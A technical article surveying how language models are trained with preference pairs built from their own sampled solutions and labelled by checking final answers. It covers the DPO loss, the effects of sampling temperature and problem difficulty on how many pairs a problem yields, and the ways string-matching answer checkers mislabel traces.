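# Preference pairs from a model's own reasoning, labelled by checking the final answer

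## What an answer-checked preference pair is and where the method came from

A language model can learn from its own attempts at a problem if the answers can be checked independently. Developers have the model solve the same problem several times, compare each final answer with a stored one, and train the model to favour an attempt that ended correctly over one that did not. These two attempts, labelled by their final answers and not by the quality of their reasoning, form an answer-checked preference pair. Most research on such pairs uses mathematics problems, which have short known answers, and a smaller part uses code and database queries.

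### One word problem, two solutions

GSM8K, a collection of nearly 9,000 grade-school word problems, contains one that Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use as their example. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in the two months together? Suppose a model produces these two solutions:

> In May Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Over both months she sold 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.

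> Natalia sold half as many clips in May, and 48 / 2 = 24. The answer is 24.

Each solution is a trace, meaning one sampled response made of written reasoning followed by a final answer. The dataset's reference answer is 72. An answer checker, usually a short program, extracts the number from the end of each trace and compares it with 72. The trace that ends in 72 becomes the chosen one, the trace that ends in 24 becomes the rejected one, and together they form a preference pair for this problem. The arithmetic in the rejected trace is correct, but the trace stops one step early. The rejected label still applies to the whole trace, including the correct division.

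Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. Pang and colleagues note that models do poorly on problems like this one when they have to answer without it. The reasoning also gives training more to act on, because changing the probability of a whole trace changes the probability of every step in it.

To get two different solutions out of one model, developers rely on chance. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so it yields the same trace on every attempt and can never produce a pair. Sampling draws the next token at random instead, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the draw departs from the favourite. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the probability of a token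 with score z at temperature γ as

$$p = \frac{\exp(z/\gamma)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\gamma)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two tokens were in play and their scores lay 2 apart, the better one would come up 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at 0.7. Over a trace of several hundred tokens, even rare departures are enough to send two attempts down different routes.

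Developers sample N traces per problem, and the pass rate p is the probability that a trace ends in the right answer. If 12 of 30 traces for the clips problem end in 72, the estimated pass rate is 0.4, and there are 12 × 18 = 216 possible pairs.

### The loss that turns a pair into training

Most work on these pairs trains with direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for responses that people had compared, but the formula is indifferent to where the label came from. For a problem x with chosen trace y_w and rejected trace y_l, the loss is

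$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole trace, which is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, normally from before this training began. The logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered the trace's probability. The constant β scales this logarithm, and a smaller β allows the model to drift further from the reference. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

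Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen trace has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected trace has one of −3. The model now gives the chosen trace about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected trace about a twentieth. The margin, which is the quantity in the large brackets, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Before the first update, both log-ratios were 0, so the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, values of −2 and −7 would give the same margin and loss, although the chosen trace would then be less probable than at the start.

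Each update pushes the probability of the chosen trace up and that of the rejected trace down, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. A new pair has a weight of 0.5, the pair in the example has 0.38, and a pair the model still ranks in the wrong order has more than 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's output could degenerate.

The form of the loss comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices, then train the language model to earn a high reward r while paying a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. That second problem has a known best solution:

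$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of choices between two options, gives the probability that a judge picks y_w over y_l as σ(r_w − r_l). Both responses answer the same x, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. This is also why a pair must contain two traces for the same problem. Traces for different problems would have different values of Z, which would not cancel.

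Checked answers fit the Bradley–Terry model a little awkwardly. People's choices imply a finite gap in reward because people disagree, but an answer checker returns the same verdict every time. That corresponds to a probability of 1, which σ does not reach at any finite margin. The loss therefore never reaches zero, and a developer can't use its minimum to decide when to stop training. Pang and colleagues chose their stopping point by accuracy on 1,000 held-out training problems.

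### From correct traces alone to pairs

Training on self-generated solutions is older than DPO, and at first it used only the correct ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out reasoning for each training problem. They kept the traces whose final answer matched the reference answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until accuracy stopped rising. For problems the model got wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 10.7%, against 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to state answers directly. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it reached 72.5%, about the same as a model thirty times larger.

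These figures are low by later standards. Without hints, only 25.0% of the GSM8K training problems contributed a trace, so most of the data was wasted. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their procedure approximates a reinforcement learning update in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so failed traces add nothing to the update.

The ReST-EM method of Singh and colleagues applied the same filter at a larger scale. They used Google's PaLM 2 models to sample 32 solutions per problem, at temperature 0.7, on MATH, a set of competition problems. They discarded those with wrong answers and fine-tuned the base model on at most ten of the remaining solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating and fitting, as ReST-EM alternates between sampling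 and fine-tuning. The larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 percentage points on the MATH test, more than it gained from fine-tuning on human-written solutions. They dropped STaR's hints because, in early trials, hints produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made use of the rejected traces. They sampled 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds from LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models, and trained the generator, the model that writes solutions, on only the correct ones, as before. They also paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and used DPO on those pairs to train a second model, a verifier. At test time, the generator wrote many candidate solutions and the verifier picked the one it assigned the highest probability. This raised accuracy over earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage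 points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on code. Part of that gain comes from extra computation at test time, since the verifier chose among 64 candidates in the headline results.

A verifier trained with plain DPO is still a language model, so it could in principle write the solutions itself. Hosseini and colleagues tried this on GSM8K. At all three values of β they tested, the verifier's ability to solve problems began to fall after a small number of updates, even as its ability to rank other solutions rose sharply. The improved ranking shows that the pairs carried information about correctness.

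A few months later, researchers trained the generator itself on the pairs, and Pang and colleagues made this work by adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen trace. At about the same time, *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) applied DPO to mathematical reasoning using errors from a different source. It took the chosen steps from the dataset's own solutions and created the rejected steps by replacing digits at random or by prompting a weaker model. With random digits, Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.4% after ordinary fine-tuning to 58.9%, so artificial mistakes can also help. The advantage of sampling from the model being trained is that the rejected traces contain mistakes it really makes, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

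### What has to be in place

The method needs reliable reference answers. Pang and colleagues assume a way to check the final answer but not the reasoning steps, and their labels depend entirely on the answers stored with the dataset. If a stored answer is wrong, the method labels a trace that reaches the same wrong answer as chosen and a correct solution as rejected.

A program must also be able to compare answers. This is easy for a number such as "72", particularly when the prompt specifies a format for the last line, and code can be checked with test cases. An essay can't be checked in either way. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, notes that open-ended writing rarely has a single best response. The model's developers built their writing pairs using scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate responses.

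Finally, the model has to produce both right and wrong answers to the same problem, because there is no pair if all N traces pass or all fail. A model can be too weak for this. Zelikman and colleagues could not get their procedure started with GPT-2, even on addition. A model can also be too strong. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models four attempts at each of 7,254 test problems, with a logic solver as a tool. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had both right and wrong attempts on 2,379 problems, while a 27-billion-parameter one did on only 153. Those were test problems, but a training set of the same difficulty would have produced very few pairs for the larger model.

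These practical conditions rest on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that traces reaching the right answer contain better reasoning than traces that don't. But a guess on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time, so a trace can reach the right answer without good reasoning.

### The method in 2026

Developers of new models now often use the same answer check in online reinforcement learning, which samples fresh traces at every update and needs no pairs. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each trace against the average of its group. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), for instance, a trace earns 1 if its extracted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO on problems that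 a program can check, chosen to keep a reward model's errors out of the training. DPO is still used where no such check exists. The developers of *Ministral 3* (2026) apply an online form of it after reinforcement learning, with a reward model as the judge, to improve conversation. The remaining argument for answer-checked pairs is mostly that they take less computing power. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) call repeated rounds of DPO a practical and widely adopted choice when computing power is limited. They describe a standard recipe that samples 8 or 16 traces per problem and pairs one that passes the check with a random one that fails.

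In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), Jang, Yeom and colleagues use answer-checked pairs to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn questions into database queries. For each training question, they sample 16 outputs with written reasoning and 16 without, count the correct ones, and build pairs that mostly contrast a correct output with an incorrect one. When all 32 are correct, they prefer the output without reasoning, so the label in those cases rewards only brevity. After ordinary fine-tuning, DPO raised accuracy modestly, from 85.3% to 86.2% on the Spider benchmark and from 57.2% to 58.2% on the harder BIRD. But adding DPO to a comparison model that always reasons cut its Spider accuracy under greedy decoding from 84.6% to 69.1%.

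## Sampling the solutions: how many, at what temperature, and which problems drop out

A problem can be used for training only if its N traces include at least one that passes the answer check and at least one that fails it. The probability of this depends on N and the pass rate p, so these determine which problems the model learns from.

### The chance that a problem yields a pair

If the traces are independent, all N of them end in the right answer with probability p^N, and all N end in a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the problem yields at least one pair, so

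$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a problem the model solves nine times in ten is as unlikely to yield a pair as one it solves one time in ten.

| Pass rate p | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 30 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 47% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 10% | 34% | 56% | 79% | 96% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18% | 57% | 81% | 96% | over 99% |
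| 0.3 or 0.7 | 42% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Eight traces are plenty for a problem the model solves about half the time, but far too few for one it almost always or almost never solves. If p is the probability that a trace is right, a developer who keeps sampling until a problem has both a right and a wrong trace needs 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 traces on average. That is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

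Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems, 200 at each of the pass rates 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. With N = 8 and at most one pair per problem, it yields about 457 pairs, 43% of them from the problems at p = 0.5. The two extreme groups make up 40% of the problems but supply only 7% of the pairs. Using every possible pair increases the imbalance, because the expected number of right–wrong combinations for a problem is N(N − 1)p(1 − p), which is 14 at p = 0.5 and about 0.6 at p = 0.99. The middle group would then supply 56% of the pairs. The answer check therefore filters problems by difficulty, even without an explicit threshold.

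The problems that produce pairs change as the model improves. A problem whose pass rate climbs from 0.5 to 0.99 nearly stops producing them, while one that climbs from 0.001 to 0.05 starts to. On a fixed set of problems, the number of new pairs eventually falls, which is why the stronger Qwen model in the logic experiment of Ganguly and colleagues gave both correct and incorrect answers on so few problems.

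Measured yields also show diminishing returns from sampling more. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao and colleagues took one pair from each problem that allowed it and varied N. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of pairs was 5,246 at N = 2, 9,692 at N = 4, 13,224 at N = 8 and 16,241 at N = 16. Eight times the sampling gave about three times the pairs and took five times the processing time. Qwen3-4B yielded 3,479 pairs at N = 2, 8,403 at N = 8 and only 8,964 at N = 16.

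The extra pairs did little for accuracy. When training used 5,000 pairs whatever the value of N, the Llama model's average on mathematics tests stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%. With all the pairs, it fell from 21.7% at N = 2 to 20.7% at N = 16, while Qwen3-8B barely moved, from 56.7% to 56.9%. The problems that enter only at large N are ones the model almost never solves, and flawed correct traces are more common among them. They also demand a larger change to the model. Raising a problem's pass rate from α to η requires a shift of at least

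$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. By this formula, going from 1/4 to 1/2 costs at least 0.14, and going from 1/16 to 1/2 at least 0.73. The Llama model's measured divergence from its reference model did rise, from 0.0031 at N = 2 to 0.0071 at N = 16. But the second run also trained on three times as many pairs, which would probably move a model further in any case.

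### What temperature changes

Temperature affects the yield by changing p itself. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) treats a question's pass rate as a function P(τ) of the temperature τ, and calls this function the question's temperature profile. If a developer samples the N traces at different temperatures, the chance of a pair becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tau_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - P(\tau_i)\bigr)$$

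Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, so P is either 0 or 1 and the yield is zero. In a pilot study with a Mistral-7B model, *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was fairly stable from temperature 0 to 1.0 and declined above that. A model can therefore have about the same average accuracy at both temperatures while producing no pairs at 0 and many at 1.0.

Solutions vary more at higher temperatures because small departures from the likeliest tokens accumulate. Suppose a trace contains twenty choices between two tokens whose scores lie 2 apart, as in the earlier example. The chance of picking the likelier token all twenty times is 70% at temperature 0.5, 8% at 1.0 and 1% at 1.5. When variety is too low, many samples are wasted on repeats. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that 30–40% of solutions were repeats by the time a model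 had produced 128. A higher temperature reduced the repetition but also lowered accuracy per sample, and beyond some point extra samples could not make up for the loss of quality. The pair formula still holds when solutions repeat, since the draws are still independent, but several pairs for one problem may then contain the same solution.

There is some reason to use higher temperatures for hard questions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solved easy questions at any temperature with few samples. When it combined several temperatures, it needed fewer of them to cover all the solvable questions if it started from the highest rather than the lowest.

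Temperature also changes the mistakes in the rejected traces. At a moderate temperature, they are mostly errors the model is prone to, while at a high temperature more of them come from unlikely tokens, such as a miscopied digit in an otherwise sound calculation. Training against these is probably less useful, because the model would seldom make them in normal use.

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) directly tested how temperature affects preference pairs, using chat requests, which have no reference answer. It ran three rounds of DPO on Gemma2-2b-it. Lowering the temperature to about 0.9 made the rejected responses harder to tell from the chosen ones and improved the trained model. Below 0.9, the two responses became almost identical and training suffered. The threshold differed between models. It may be lower when answers are checked, since two nearly identical traces still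 form a clear pair if one ends in 72 and the other in 24.

### Changing the temperature between rounds

Training changes which temperature works best. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 chat responses was between 1.2 and 1.3. Pang and colleagues raised their sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 after two rounds, hoping to keep getting enough wrong traces.

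Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, measured the best setting at each round. They tried several temperatures on 600 MATH problems and kept the one with the highest average "balance score", which for a single problem is

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

Here n is the number of traces selected for training, n′ is the number of unique correct traces among them, and n* is the number wanted per problem. The limit of 1 keeps easy problems from dominating the score. The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth, and stayed near 1.1 for the remaining four. Adjusting temperature alone raised a Mistral-7B model's accuracy from 46.8% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 25.0% on MATH. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the selected traces instead of building pairs. They selected traces by the sum of the answer check and a reward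 model's rating, so wrong traces could be included, which would lower the balance score. A developer building pairs would need a score that also rewards finding wrong traces.

*Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* (2024) used the opposite schedule, lowering the temperature over successive rounds of DPO for a model that wrote Python functions. Duplicates increased, but fewer functions failed to run, and the number of usable ones rose slightly. Lowering the temperature makes sense when much of the output is broken, but a model that already solves most of its mathematics problems produces too few wrong traces.

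Online reinforcement learning faces the same shortage, because a GRPO group whose traces are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raised the temperature only for problems that had stopped providing one. On Qwen2.5-3B, increments of 0.02 up to a ceiling of 1.2 worked best, and either a larger increment or a higher ceiling lowered accuracy. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), the temperature was learned during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the best of three fixed temperatures by 1.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 1.7 with eight. Neither experiment built pairs, but a per-problem temperature would be easy to use when sampling solutions for them, and it avoids degrading the traces for problems that already yield pairs.

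### Getting hard problems back into the set

Sampling every problem equally leaves the hardest problems the most underrepresented. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that MetaMathQA, a popular collection of model-written solutions, had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems. The hardest level was the largest in the original data but accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions.

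They tried two other rules, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model to write the solutions. "Uniform" keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct traces. "Prop2Diff" sets each problem's target number of correct traces in proportion to its share of wrong ones, up to 192 for the hardest problems. After fine-tuning on about 590,000 examples in each case, Llama3-8B scored 39.7% on MATH with equal sampling, 45.3% with Uniform and 46.6% with Prop2Diff. Scores on GSM8K, which has fewer hard problems, changed by less than a point either way. Two models that started out stronger, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B, gained only about a point on average across six tests.

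Uniform needed up to about 2,000 traces per problem, and 5 million in total, to bring 90% of problems up to their targets. Prop2Diff needed up to about 8,000 per problem, and more than 15 million in total. Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million traces, which took 160 days on a single A100 processor or the equivalent. They suggest that a lower target could save much of this computation with little loss.

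Sampling in stages takes less compute. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples 2 traces for every problem, then 10 more for those with no correct trace, then 100 more for those still without one. A problem with p = 0.5 gets between 4 and 5 traces on average. One with p = 0.01 gets about 100 and has a 68% chance of at least one correct trace. But sampling stops after the first stage that produces a correct trace, so a problem with p = 0.99 nearly always ends with two correct traces and no wrong one. To produce pairs, the rule must also resample problems that lack a wrong trace.

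Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human solution to the chosen set, which requires no sampling and gives every problem at least one chosen solution. They still had to drop problems with no wrong trace. A single solution also gives the model little to learn from. When Tong and colleagues made sure that every hard problem had at least one correct model-written solution, accuracy on MATH hardly improved. They also note that human solutions tend to be less detailed than a model's, so adding them introduces a difference in style between chosen and rejected traces.

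Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MARGE*, changed the pass rate by restarting the model partway through an existing trace. On problems with a pass rate of 0.5 or below, they continued from the intermediate steps of a correct trace, which makes another success more likely. On easier problems, they continued from a wrong trace. Both choices move the pass rate towards the middle of the table, where pairs are plentiful. With reinforcement learning on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, this rule reached 61.08% on MATH, compared with 60.21% when the starting trace was chosen at random and 59.91% when it was always correct. It required 3.3 times as much generation for models whose traces had about five steps, and 4.9 times as much for those whose traces had about eight. When they sampled less, so that training time roughly matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage was smaller (60.67% against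 59.81%).

### How many pairs to take from each problem

A cap on pairs per problem limits the weight of the middle group. In an early example, Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 traces per problem in one variant of their method and kept at most 16, no more than 8 of them correct.

It is less clear where to set the cap. Pang and colleagues took 10 pairs per problem, and doubling that number raised GSM8K accuracy after one round from 73.1% to 74.8%. Gao and colleagues found that plain DPO did best on MATH, at 57.24%, with a sixteenth of the available pairs, and fell to 51.38% with all of them. Using all the pairs also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 85.90% to 83.77%, although scores on a college mathematics test improved. The results are compatible, since doubling is a much smaller step than a sixteenfold increase, and Pang and colleagues also used a different loss.

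Capping the number of pairs per problem doesn't stop rare traces from being repeated. Pang and colleagues reuse solutions from the shorter of the chosen and rejected lists until they have enough pairs. A problem with one correct trace among 30 has two chosen solutions, that trace and the human one, so each appears in five of the ten pairs. If the trace reached its answer by luck, the model still trains on it five times.

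### Selecting problems by the model's own results

A developer can also use the model's recent results to decide which problems to sample next. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, call their version SAI-DPO. It starts from 400,000 mathematics problems, which a second model labels by topic and a clustering algorithm sorts into 150 groups. In each of eight rounds, the current model attempts a small sample of problems, about 1% of the data, eight times each at temperature 1. Problems that it always or never solves drop out, and the harder half of the remainder forms an error set E. Group i, with problems C_i out of a total of M, then receives the weight

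$$W_i = \frac{|C_i|}{M}\,\bigl(|C_i \cap E| + 1\bigr)$$

so topics with many errors come up more often. From about 20,000 problems selected this way, the method pairs one random right trace with one random wrong trace per problem and keeps the hardest 70% of the pairs. A problem counts as harder if fewer of its eight traces are right, with the number of steps and then the length breaking ties.

SAI-DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Math-Base's average score across eight tests from 40.4% to 53.7%, using 48,000 pairs. Iterative DPO on randomly chosen problems reached 52.0% with 67,000 pairs. PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, reached 54.6% but used 400,000 samples. SAI-DPO's advantage over random choice was 1.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B.

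The comparison runs suggest that choosing topics mattered more than the final cut by difficulty. Without the cut, which removed the easiest solvable problems, the average was 53.8%, so the cut saved training time but didn't improve the model. The run without the cut also scored 34.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 23.7% with it, though a 30-problem test is noisy. Without the topic weights, accuracy fell to 51.4%, slightly below random selection. Training on only the hardest half gave 52.1%, and training on an equally large easy set gave 43.3%. Ordering the problems by another model's difficulty scores gave 49.9%, also worse than random selection, so it is better to measure difficulty on the model being trained.

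### Signs of a skewed set

The simplest check is to plot two histograms of pass rates, one for all the problems and one for the pairs. In the example of 1,000 problems above, the first would be flat and the second would peak at 0.5. If a dataset has human difficulty ratings, comparing the problems and pairs by rating shows whether the hardest level has disappeared, as it largely had in MetaMathQA.

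Problems with no right trace should be counted separately from those with no wrong trace, because the two call for different fixes. The first call for more samples or easier problems, and the second for a higher temperature or harder problems. In the SAI-DPO experiments, random selection drew 160,000 problems over eight rounds and got 67,000 pairs from them, so about 58% yielded nothing, but a developer can't choose a fix from that total alone. The balance between the two kinds of loss is likely to shift over the rounds, since the number of hard problems shrank as training went on.

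Small samples make both checks unreliable. A problem with no correct trace in eight attempts could still have a pass rate as high as 0.31 (the upper 95% confidence limit), and even after 30 failures the limit is close to 0.1. It is safer to estimate the histogram from a few hundred problems with many fresh traces each.

Some of the problems with the lowest measured pass rates are easy. If the reference answer is wrong, or the answer checker can't parse the model's answer format, a model that solves the problem every time has a measured pass rate of zero. Any rule that gives hard problems more samples will give these the most, and when the reference answer is wrong, the trace that finally passes is wrong too. Rao and colleagues tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0. The model produced a trace matching the false answer in 4.3% of cases at N =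 2 and in 28.1% at N = 16. Reading a few dozen of the never-solved problems by hand before drawing more samples takes little effort and can catch these errors.

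## Checking the final answer: how string matching mislabels solutions

The yield formula in the previous section assumes that the answer checker is always right. Real checkers sometimes pass a wrong final answer (a false acceptance) and sometimes fail a right one (a false rejection), usually because the model wrote it in an unexpected form. Either error can put a trace on the wrong side of a preference pair. The number of pairs affected depends on the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

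### From a trace to a verdict

A typical checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from the trace, standardizes how it is written, and compares it with the reference answer, first as text, then as a number, and finally as an algebraic expression. The answer passes as soon as one comparison succeeds.

Extraction is easiest when the prompt tells the model to put its answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it. If the box is missing, some checkers fail the trace, while others fall back on the last line or the last number. For the clips problem, whose answer is 72, a last-number rule fails the correct answer "72, or 6 dozen" because it extracts the 6, and passes the wrong answer "24, not 72" because it extracts the 72. If a trace hits the length limit before the model gives its answer, a checker that requires a box fails it even if the reasoning was sound, and a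 last-number rule judges it by the last number before the cutoff. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

Normalisation then removes spaces, dollar signs around formulas, the comma in 72,000 and a full stop at the end. A checker that leaves the full stop marks "72." wrong when the reference answer is "72". Removing too much can make wrong answers match. If the checker deletes every comma, "7,2", meaning the two solutions 7 and 2, becomes "72". If it deletes units, 72 metres matches 72 centimetres.

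An exact match compares the two strings character by character, so 0.5 fails against 1/2. A numeric comparison converts both to numbers and allows for rounding. One common rule passes an answer y for a reference answer y* if

$$|y - y^*| \le 10^{-4}\,|y^*|$$

This rule accepts 0.5 for 1/2 but rejects 0.33 for 1/3, which is 1% off. The permitted gap also grows with the reference answer. When the reference answer is 10,000, the gap is 1, so 10,001 is accepted even if the problem asked for an exact count. A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 avoids this but accepts 0.00002 for 0.00001.

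For a symbolic comparison, an algebra program parses both expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. This test accepts (x + 1)² when the reference answer is x² + 2x + 1. The parser can crash on unfamiliar notation or run out of time, and many checkers count a crash as a failed answer. The program doesn't use the question, so it also misses equivalences that depend on context, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes or, in geometry, 0.5π and 90° (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). It can also accept an answer that only restates the problem. If the problem is to factor x² − 1, the program accepts "x² − 1" because it is equivalent to the reference answer.

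### How often checkers are wrong

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly mark correct answers wrong. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, sampled responses from several models and had GPT-4o label each final answer as correct or incorrect. This produced 8,000 labelled examples, and GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 of them. They then tested three widely used checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For all three, more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct (precision). But they passed only 86% of correct answers on average (recall), and 78% on the most difficult set. Recall was also lower for stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%.

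The high precision depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with, so it would be lower on harder problems. If half of the answers are right and 86% of those pass, a precision of 99% means that about 0.9% of the wrong answers pass too. With the same pass rates, precision would be about 84% on problems the model solves one time in twenty.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four traces for each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified and kept the 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models then judged each one again. Both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) right, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. In one source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the failed answers were right. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences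 in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The 38.5% is the share of failed traces that were right, which differs from the false rejection rate, the share of right traces that failed. It is the more useful number for preference pairs because rejected traces are drawn from the failed ones. But the failed traces here include those from problems on which every trace failed, and such problems yield no pairs.

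Much of the variation comes from the checker's settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection had to be an error, and recorded 307,420 verdicts from four configurations. The table counts only the answer forms that each configuration is designed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
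|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows are settings of the same library, yet they disagreed on about half of the answers. A trailing full stop or a line break caused far more failures than difficult algebra did. The cascade failed an answer only when it crashed trying to parse it. It was also the only one of the four to pass answers that were off by one. As the tolerance formula predicts, it passed all of these when the reference answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller.

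These percentages are not error rates in training, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions Xin tested. A model that always boxes a bare number would seldom trigger the worst failures. Real traces still caused plenty of disagreement in Xin's second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026). Human annotators labelled 5,556 traces from a small Qwen model, in a sample that included many cases on which the checkers disagreed. Exact match agreed with the annotators on 75.9% of the traces, and a normalised match on 89.5%. The best method depended on the form of the answer. For answers with units, exact match agreed with the annotators 60.3% of the time and a numeric comparison always did. For answers ending in a full stop, the numeric comparison agreed 75.0% of the time and exact match 83.8%.

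### What the errors do to preference pairs

A checker with a low error rate can still mislabel a trace in a large share of the pairs, because every pair needs one trace that passed and one that failed, and one of the two may be rare. Suppose the checker fails 10% of right answers and passes 1% of wrong ones, roughly in line with Huang and colleagues' measurements. Of 1,000 traces for problems with a pass rate of 0.9, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The checker fails 90 of the right ones and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 52% of the failed traces are actually wrong. At a pass rate of 0.05, the checker passes 45 of the 50 right traces and 9 or 10 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 83% of the chosen traces are actually right.

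With a for the false acceptance rate and b for the false rejection rate, and with errors that strike traces independently, the general formulas are

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{failed}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pb}$$

| True pass rate p | Chosen traces truly right | Rejected traces truly wrong | Pairs with both labels correct |
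|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | over 99% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 99% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.99 | over 99% | 9% | 9% |

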